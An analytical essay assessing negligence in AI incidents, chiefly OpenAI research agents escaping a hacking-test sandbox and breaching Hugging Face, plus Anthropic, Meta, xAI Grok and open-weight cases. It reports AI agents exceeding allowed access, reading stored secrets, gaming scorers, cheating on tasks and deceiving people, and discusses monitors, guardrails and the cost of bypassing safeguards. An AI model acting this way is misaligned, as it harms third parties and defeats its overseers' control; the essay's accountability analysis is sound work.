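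This reasoning is sound, and Hugging Face encountered the same problem as the defender. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the records of the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead.

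However, the argument only justifies switching off safeguards that would change the score. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and alerts a person when something looks wrong does not make the agent worse at its task. OpenAI used such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not run them on these evaluations. That left the sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct connection to the internet, as the main barrier between the agents and everyone else.

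Two models were involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers in a version with safeguards. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage.

### The warnings from May to July

The trouble began during ordinary training, before any of these security tests. On 8 May an agent assigned to complete a spreadsheet needed files from the internet, which it was not allowed to access, and it tried to break out but failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded. Around that time an internal team noticed disallowed internet access and contact between agents that should have been working separately. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes no response to this discovery, and in July the leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of its significance.

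Training was also making the problem worse. OpenAI later found that some agents had earned rewards after probing and exploiting the systems around them, and that this behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OODA Loop's *What Happened* stresses that the early misbehaviour arose outside any cybersecurity evaluation that might have excused it. This criticism is fair, because the need to measure dangerous abilities cannot explain why nobody followed up on a spreadsheet agent that tried to break out.

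On 27 June, a Saturday, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using an internal software service to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, so it continued. The test had given the agents particular targets, which did not include OpenAI's own network, but the staff may have thought the activity was normal for agents in a hacking test.

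The agents' activity crashed the same internal service late on 4 July. Responders investigating the next day found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. This time the staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had discovered and reported the flaw to the software's maker. They then put a rebuilt version into use. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again within about a day.

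### The break-in

The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted for its test environment. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, and in less than 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, the machines that serve Hugging Face's users, and took full control of at least one machine. They collected passwords and keys, saw some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's log of the attack has more than 17,000 events.

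Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the groups found about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents already knew how to produce answers without solving the tasks properly, and were looking for a way to convince the automatic scorer that they had solved them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check whether the tasks had been solved properly, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

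Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. It reported the attack to the police and announced it on 16 July, still not knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe.

OpenAI's agents were still active inside OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the company's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and told Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. The company had taken a week from the end of the break-in to discover that its own agents had carried it out.

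The damage was well short of a catastrophe. OpenAI's customer data were unaffected, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that other developers download from it. The agents also used accounts on four other services, but OpenAI has found no evidence of wider harm there. The damage was limited largely by luck, because the agents went wherever seemed likely to have information about the scorer. Forlini says a similar breach might hit a bank or a hospital.

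### The missing precautions and what they would have cost

The cheapest precaution was to stop the test on 27 June, or to keep it stopped after 5 July. Neither company has published the cost of the break-in. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, but that request does not measure the loss. Suppose the loss was a tenth of that, or $10 million, and that a two-week halt to close off every route to the internet would have cost $1 million. Under the Hand formula, OpenAI had a duty to halt the test if doing so would have cut the chance of a break-in by more than 10 percentage points. The agents had just taken over a service through a previously unknown flaw, so the chance that they would find another was probably higher than that. The halt also would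 not have kept any customer waiting for the research model, because OpenAI was never going to release it.

The second missing precaution was monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July might have done worse, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring after studying the incident. Monitoring would still have cost little, because OpenAI had already built the monitors and only needed to run them on more of its work.

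OpenAI's review also concludes that guardrails it already used in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The evidence differs between the three guardrails it examined:

| Guardrail | What OpenAI found afterwards | Could it have stayed on during the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous requests | They would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym | No, because they would also have blocked the hacking that the test was meant to measure |
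| Standing instructions to stay within bounds | The tendency to attack outside systems can fall to under 1% of its earlier level | Probably, if the instructions allowed attacks on the test's own targets |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked | Probably, on the same condition |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, and OpenAI calls the results for the last two guardrails preliminary. If those results are confirmed, OpenAI could have measured the models' full abilities while keeping the models away from other people's computers.

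The harm was foreseeable by 5 July at the latest. Nobody could have predicted the particular flaw, but foreseeability in negligence law usually requires only that a careful person would have expected that kind of harm. OpenAI knew by then that agents in this evaluation would attack systems outside their task and could find flaws that human experts had missed. It also had reason to expect trouble from the test itself, because ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible, and there were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Dropping them would have made the test safer, but it would also have removed the hardest tasks from a test of the limits of the models' abilities.

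All of these measures except the guardrails needed somebody to read a warning correctly. A sandbox with no direct or indirect path to the internet would have worked regardless of what the staff noticed or intended, and so would an automatic stop. An earlier incident at OpenAI had shown why an automatic stop is useful, when a faulty GPT-2 training run continued overnight while the researchers slept.

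### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI has a serious defense. It runs the evaluations to design safeguards, and a lab that skipped them would release models without knowing how well they could hack. Its staff had tested the sandbox, and even the software's maker did not know about the flaw that the agents used. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which very persistent models faced impossible tasks and led one another to misbehave. It also argues that the warnings are clearer in hindsight.

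The first of these points shows that the test was worth running, which few people dispute, but not that OpenAI ran it carefully. The unknown flaw is a better excuse, although cybersecurity experts blamed a human mistake in setting up the test environment, according to TechCrunch's *How an OpenAI's human mistake led to the AI-powered hack* (2026). A sandbox built to hold expert hackers should not depend on one piece of software having no undiscovered flaws.

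OpenAI's failure to act on the May warning, and perhaps the June one, is partly excusable, because security teams deal with many false alarms and real ones are easier to recognise in hindsight. That is a poor excuse for resuming the tests on 7 July, two days after responders had found that agents controlled an internal service. OpenAI conceded in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post of the same day it wrote "should have", which is close to an admission of negligence.

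OpenAI has since tightened its controls. It paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was still on hold in late August. OpenAI removed the compromised software service from the test environment and is putting two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk work. It now requires monitors to run whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation.

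Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. If staff had followed this rule on 19 July, they would have paused the runs by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

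Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI will now accept a commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in August the company was delaying the release of its upcoming Astra model while it re-evaluated its safety practices. OpenAI also moved staff onto security and safety work, which it acknowledged had been costly and had delayed its research.

American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence, because that might discourage companies from making them. OpenAI's repairs still help show how large the burden of precaution was. Most rely on well-known methods, and the company put several in place within days.

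### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. PBS reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed the break-ins until that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

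These agents did not need an unknown flaw to get out, because their test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed this on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, a contractor that helped run the tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched that of a fictional target, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes another case, in which a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

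The precaution Anthropic missed was even easier than the one OpenAI missed. It would have taken a minute to try opening a public web page from inside the test environment. But there is no public evidence that Anthropic's staff saw an alarm and let the tests continue. Casar's office asked whether anyone had warned the company of the risk, and complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered.

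On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a milder set of incidents from tests of agents on live websites. On 18 July, one agent had sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, posing as someone who might know about it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police website had marked the tip as spam, but the department called the delay "unacceptable".

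Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website after practice versions of the forms failed to load (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*). Officials had processed none of them. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, notes that Anthropic described the system responsible as a "non-frontier research agent", so even a model that is not among the most capable can cause trouble for a police force.

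The dates are the most troubling part of the visa case. One application went in during May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). By then Anthropic had already announced that its models had attacked three real organisations during tests. Its July review had looked for agents that got online from environments that should have been sealed, but the agents in the visa case had internet access by design. A careful lab would have checked both kinds of environment. Anthropic has switched off internet access in all its internal tests of Claude until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The White House responded by ordering AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately.

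In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that specialises in safety testing, revealed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to hack real people and organisations during one of its own cybersecurity tests.

Common practice did not excuse the owner of the tugboat without a radio, so this list is a weak defence of OpenAI, even though a mistake that so many expert organisations make may be hard to avoid. Common practice became a weaker excuse for any lab after 21 July, when the news showed labs what their agents might do.

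### Negligence, recklessness or bad luck

Negligence best describes OpenAI's conduct as a whole. Bad luck explains why the software had a flaw and why Hugging Face was the victim, but over six weeks staff saw agents go where they were not allowed and kept running them. A reasonable lab would have monitored the tests and kept them stopped after 5 July.

The case for recklessness rests mainly on two decisions, on 27 June and 7 July, when people who knew that agents had misbehaved let the tests continue or resume. But the staff who restarted the tests had fixed the flaw they knew about and apparently believed that this was enough, which suggests poor judgement more than disregard of a known danger. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but courts are more reluctant to combine what several employees knew separately into one guilty state of mind. At OpenAI,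 one team saw the unauthorised internet access in May, and other people made the decisions in July.

This verdict could change, because the account of what staff knew comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out all three warnings. California has sued OpenAI over what the state counts as more than 80 incidents, and the case may make internal messages public. If they show that someone argued for stopping the tests and was overruled to save time, OpenAI's conduct would be better described as reckless.

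OpenAI had monitoring software, responders on call and a board committee on safety. People who worry about careless developers often have in mind small labs with few staff and no security team, but OpenAI's size was part of the problem, because the warning in May did not reach the people who needed it. Hugging Face, a much smaller company, noticed the attack first. This does not prove that large labs are more careless than small ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had logs to search, while a small developer without logs might have a similar incident and never learn of it.

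For now, the labs with the most capable models can do the most damage by being careless. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, the lag Epoch AI estimated, anyone could download a model with the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol by early 2027. Open models would take longer to match the more capable research model. A small developer could then run the same kind of test with nobody on call to respond to a weekend alert.

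## xAI's Grok releases, 2025 and 2026

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made its best-known mistakes in public through its chatbot Grok, whereas OpenAI's agents did their damage from inside a private test. xAI has owned the social network X since March 2025. Anyone on X can mention Grok's account in a post and get a public reply that nobody at xAI sees before it appears.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

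At about 11 p.m. California time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the code that passes instructions to Grok's account. The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off the account's written replies at about 3 p.m., 16 hours after the update, and deleted many of the posts.

xAI apologised on 12 July and gave a fairly detailed explanation. The update had accidentally restored some old instructions, and experiments with the wording led xAI to blame three of them. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and be engaging. The result was that Grok echoed extremist posts when it should have declined to answer. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault.

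On this account the posts were an accident, but xAI had also been deliberately loosening Grok's restrictions. A few days earlier, it had added a line to Grok's published instructions telling the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on 8 July. Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI did not test the update on a sample of real posts, including hateful ones, before using it on X. Such a test would have taken perhaps a few hours, and xAI ran much the same experiments afterwards to find the cause. The harm was also easy to foresee. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot on the same social network, within a day of its launch because users had taught it to post racist messages. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed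 an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and promised to review all such changes and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Yet less than two months later, a faulty change ran for 16 hours. A filter that checked Grok's replies for hate speech and paused the account after several hits would probably have stopped the posts much sooner, whatever the instructions said.

### Grok 4 and its late model card

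xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after it had silenced the account. It published no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and, usually, its safety tests. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major labs. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who admitted to being reluctant to criticise a competitor, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. It had not published the results.

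Marks was right about the strongest labs, but not every lab had adopted their practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which graded seven companies just before the launch, found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. It gave xAI an F for risk assessment and a D overall, and urged the company to publish its evaluations in future model cards. Some leading labs had lapses too. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a model card in April 2025, and Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late.

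xAI published a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. According to the card, the model scored above human experts on several tests of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and xAI used filters to block requests about biological and chemical weapons. Writing up tests that a company has already run takes days, not months, so the delay saved xAI very little.

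The harm from the delay is harder to establish, because publishing a test result does not by itself make a model safer. If xAI had tested Grok 4 thoroughly and had its filters working on 9 July, it was secretive but not negligent towards the public. But outsiders could not check this during the six weeks when millions of people could use the model. A rule that a model cannot go on sale until its model card is public would have solved this problem regardless of xAI's motives.

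### The image editing of December 2025 and January 2026

In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok without the poster's permission. Users could also reply to a photograph and tell Grok what to change. Many told it to undress women, and some did the same with pictures of children. Grok posted the results publicly, often beneath the victim's post.

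The two main estimates of the scale come from AI Forensics, a research group, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images AI Forensics found showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, or roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Its total is approximate because it extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million and could not tell which of the people had consented. X had also sued the group, unsuccessfully, over earlier research. But even if the estimate for children were ten times too high, the true number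 would be over 2,000 in those 11 days.

xAI restricted the tool in stages. On 9 January it limited image requests to Grok's account to paying subscribers, though other people could still use the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office objected that this merely turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would stop putting real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block such requests in places where the images were illegal. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, noted reports that the change did not cover the Grok assistant built into X, and that on the morning of 15 January people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make pictures of real people in swimwear. Reuters later found that Grok would still produce sexualised images even when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to The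 News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so on 11 January, and both kept the block in place until X promised better safeguards. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing the images. On 26 January, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features before introducing them in the EU. Ireland's data protection regulator began an inquiry in February.

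In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X on 12 January, a week after first contacting the company. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. It said in February that the Online Safety Act limits what it can do about AI chatbots, and its investigation covers X but not the separate Grok app. As of 14 October, Ofcom had not ruled. It had dropped age checks from the investigation because X had improved them, and was moving on to decide whether X had met its duties on illegal content.

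### How carelessness and malice combined

Many of the users were malicious, since they meant to humiliate the people in the pictures, but xAI made such pictures extremely easy to produce. Before Grok offered this, someone who wanted one usually had to find a specialised "nudifying" app or learn to run an image model at home. On X it took one sentence and a few seconds. Even a safeguard that a determined person could get round would have stopped most of the casual abuse, because people who act on a whim rarely go to much trouble.

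Grok had some limits, and most of the images showed people in bikinis or underwear, not naked. But it lacked a common safeguard, and nothing reliably prevented it from making such images from a stranger's photograph. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated images of child abuse, reports that developers of closed models already run classifiers on both the requests and the finished images, and hire people to attack a model before release to find the requests that get through.

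Kale and colleagues also note that American law forbids anyone to generate sexual images of children, even to test a safeguard, so developers test related requests or avoid the subject. The law excuses gaps in a filter for that material, but not the absence of a simpler test. xAI could have asked adult volunteers for photographs of themselves and checked whether Grok would undress them.

Assuming a tenth of a cent per image, running a filter on all 4.6 million images would have cost $4,600. Building the filter would have cost more, and it would have refused some harmless requests, such as those involving a user's own holiday pictures. Even if all this came to $1 million, it would be about $43 for each of the estimated 23,000 images of children, without counting the images of adults. Under the Hand formula, xAI clearly should have taken this precaution.

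xAI could hardly have been surprised, either. Journalists had reported in May 2025 that users were asking Grok to remove women's clothes. That August, Grok's video tool had produced topless clips of Taylor Swift for a reporter who had not asked for nudity. Kale and colleagues cite a survey in which 1 in 17 American teenagers said that they had been victims of deepfake nudes. One of the things Ofcom is examining, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. If nobody did, that was probably the cheapest precaution of all.

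If photo editing in Grok had been off by default until the person who posted the photograph switched it on, strangers could not have used the button on most of the victims' pictures, whatever xAI intended. The filter would still have been necessary, because someone could have uploaded a copy.

### Where negligence ends and permissiveness begins

xAI has given several reasons for its approach. Musk presents Grok as a truth-seeking alternative to chatbots that Musk considers too politically correct. During the scandal over the images, Musk said that Grok's operating principle was to obey local law, and blamed unexpected results on "adversarial hacking" that xAI would fix at once. In early January X put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates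 Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. Musk also accused the British government of wanting to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

The complaint about over-cautious chatbots has some merit. A model that refuses reasonable requests is less useful, and that loss is part of the burden of any safeguard. A company may also openly decide to allow crude jokes or nude pictures of imaginary adults, as xAI did, without being negligent. But the free speech argument is much weaker for pictures of real people who never agreed to appear in them. The hacking defence is factually wrong, since most users simply typed what they wanted. Punishing users afterwards is sensible, but thousands of people may already have seen the picture by then.

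A negligent developer, unlike a deliberately permissive one, would have been alarmed and changed the product if someone had described the outcome in advance. The antisemitic posts look like negligence by this test, because xAI wanted Grok to be blunt but shut it down when it praised Hitler. The missing model card was a choice, but probably one more about paperwork and speed than about danger.

xAI may have been merely negligent when X introduced the image-editing button, if it did not expect abuse on this scale. But The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could produce sexual images of children and celebrities. If so, the launch was already reckless. The company certainly knew of the abuse by 5 January, when Ofcom contacted X. Four days later, it chose to let the harm continue by keeping the feature running for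 paying users. Given the number of images, the *Model Penal Code* might class that decision as knowing, not merely reckless.

### How much developers differ

These episodes might suggest that some AI companies are careful and others, like xAI, are not, and tests from December 2026 partly support this. The AI security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. An agent cheats if it finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly, or if it crosses a boundary along the way. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report it. Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios and repeated every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

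| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between 0.8% and 50.9% is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences may be. For example, the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are a good reason for other groups to repeat the tests, but they don't justify dismissing the results.

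Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result, though few people would call Google the most careless of these companies. The model cheated nearly eight times as often as Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The ranking also depends on the danger being tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all deceived their suppliers when each ran a simulated vending machine business. Someone choosing an agent should therefore look at the results for that particular model and task.

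### What Grok's record says about dangerous capabilities

None of these harms was catastrophic, although the edited pictures hurt a great many people.

xAI released the product, waited for complaints and then added the safeguard or published the document. This order is worrying because a safeguard added after a complaint would come too late if a model had already given someone instructions for making a pathogen. A company can delete a hateful post, though sometimes only after people have copied it, but it cannot recall those instructions.

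But a company that is relaxed about offensive content may still be strict about weapons. xAI's filters for biological and chemical requests suggest that it treats the two differently, and Musk has warned for more than a decade that AI could endanger humanity. A direct test of those safeguards is better evidence than the scandals. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes one that the research group FAR.AI ran in July 2026, which estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from four leading models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no general method of bypassing the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000. The safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to bypass, and the costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold.

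This supports the worry about xAI and extends it to Google. It also shows that a developer's care in one area is weak evidence of its care in another. In the same month that GPT-5.6 Sol held out against FAR.AI's attacks, OpenAI was running a version of the model without the usual safeguards in the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

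## Open-weight releases without published safety tests

xAI needed 16 hours to silence Grok after the faulty update of July 2025, but it could do so because the model ran on its own machines. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that option. People who have downloaded the files can go on using and copying them, even if the developer deletes the original. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, according to Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*.

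Publishing the weights also removes most of the safeguards. A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, keep logs and ban customers, but it can't do this when people run the model themselves. The downloaded model will still refuse some requests because it was trained to, but users can remove those refusals with further training. Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200, and people who fine-tune a model for other purposes sometimes do it by accident. The developer can't see what happens on other people's computers, so it may never learn that its model has helped someone commit a crime.

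A developer has a duty to test a model more thoroughly before publishing its weights, because the release is permanent. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing an unnoticed ability that would do $2 million of harm a month. If the developer hosts the model and would notice and fix the problem after two months, the expected harm is 0.1 × 2 × $2 million, or $400,000. If it publishes the weights and criminals can use the ability for three years, the expected harm is 0.1 × 36 × $2 million, or $7.2 million. Under the Hand formula, a $1 million test that would reliably reveal the ability is required before publishing the weights, but not before hosting the model.

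### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, and they rarely publish safety results for them. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, reports that SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models. Only nine models, or 1.1% of the total, had results published by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

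SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a particular version of a model, on matters such as harmful answers, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy and dangerous capabilities. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a Russian account of the review, adds that results for 16 models came out after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Of the nine prompt disclosures, only four described how the model behaved, and only three covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

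These figures do not show that the companies skipped the tests, because some testing happens out of public view. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. But most of the institute's reported results are anonymised, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so readers cannot match those results to specific models.

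The 3.6% is also a poor estimate of how often developers neglect tests they should have run. It gives a small variant from 2022 the same weight as a flagship from 2026, though the small model may have been too weak to be worth testing for weapons risks. The sample probably includes many models that nobody can download, since ByteDance and Baidu kept their main models closed for years. SemiAnalysis sells research and benefits from a striking number, although the count is simple enough for someone else to repeat. The most serious problem is that the count has no American or European comparison. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to the American company xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

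Companies that release open-weight models without safety results still publish pages of benchmark scores at launch, and a company with good safety results would have a strong reason to include them. Their absence is therefore some evidence that the results were bad or that nobody ran the tests. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for the omission that covers nearly all recent flagship models.

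One explanation for the missing results is that nobody required them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and Chinese regulators concentrate on content and information security. Several people told the Asia Society that American limits on chip exports leave labs with less computing power for testing. That may be true of smaller labs, but a shortage of computing power cannot explain why a company would withhold results from tests it has already run.

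### What model cards contain

An audit of model cards seems much more encouraging. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields.

| | SemiAnalysis | Chae and colleagues |
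|---|---|---|
| Sample | 857 releases by nine Chinese companies | The 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, from any developer |
| What counted | A published test result for that version of the model | Safety-specific content in the model card, which they looked for by keyword |
| Share that had it | 3.6% | 75.2% |

Both figures can be right, because a card can mention safety without reporting a test. A warning that the model "may generate harmful content" counts as safety language, but a downloader can't learn from it how often the model does so, who checked, or what happens when someone tries to bypass its refusals. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on such disclaimers. The samples also differ. Meta's and Google's cards contained many safety terms, while Qwen's, which made up about a fifth of the sample, contained few.

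Weixin Liang and colleagues similarly found in a 2024 audit of about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face that developers were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between how often people download a model and how much safety information its card contains, so user demand is not pushing developers to write better cards. Licences do not make up for weak cards. Only 21.2% of the models had an acceptable-use policy, and 61.4% had permissive licences, which generally do not allow developers to ban particular uses. Even where a ban is legally valid, the developer usually cannot detect violations.

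Hugging Face could help by asking for test results whenever someone uploads a large model, and by labelling the model "untested" if the answer is blank. A developer who had merely not thought about testing would then have to think about it before the release, when they could still hold the model back. This would not stop a malicious uploader, who would lie or go elsewhere.

### Kimi K3 and testing from outside

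Outsiders can run some of the safety tests that a developer doesn't run or publish. Moonshot, a company in Beijing, launched its Kimi K3 model on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the model could hack and published preliminary findings on 23 July.

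The first test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking as of June. But UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 never ran its own code on a target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The second test simulated a company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the test shows at most a threat to small, badly protected companies.

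One success in ten is also weak evidence about K3's true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker with a copy of the weights can keep trying. At a true rate of 10%, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, even on Moonshot's own service, so a criminal who downloaded the model would have had few effective safeguards to remove. By contrast, UK AISI and CAISI had to switch off the safeguards on the American models to measure what those models could do.

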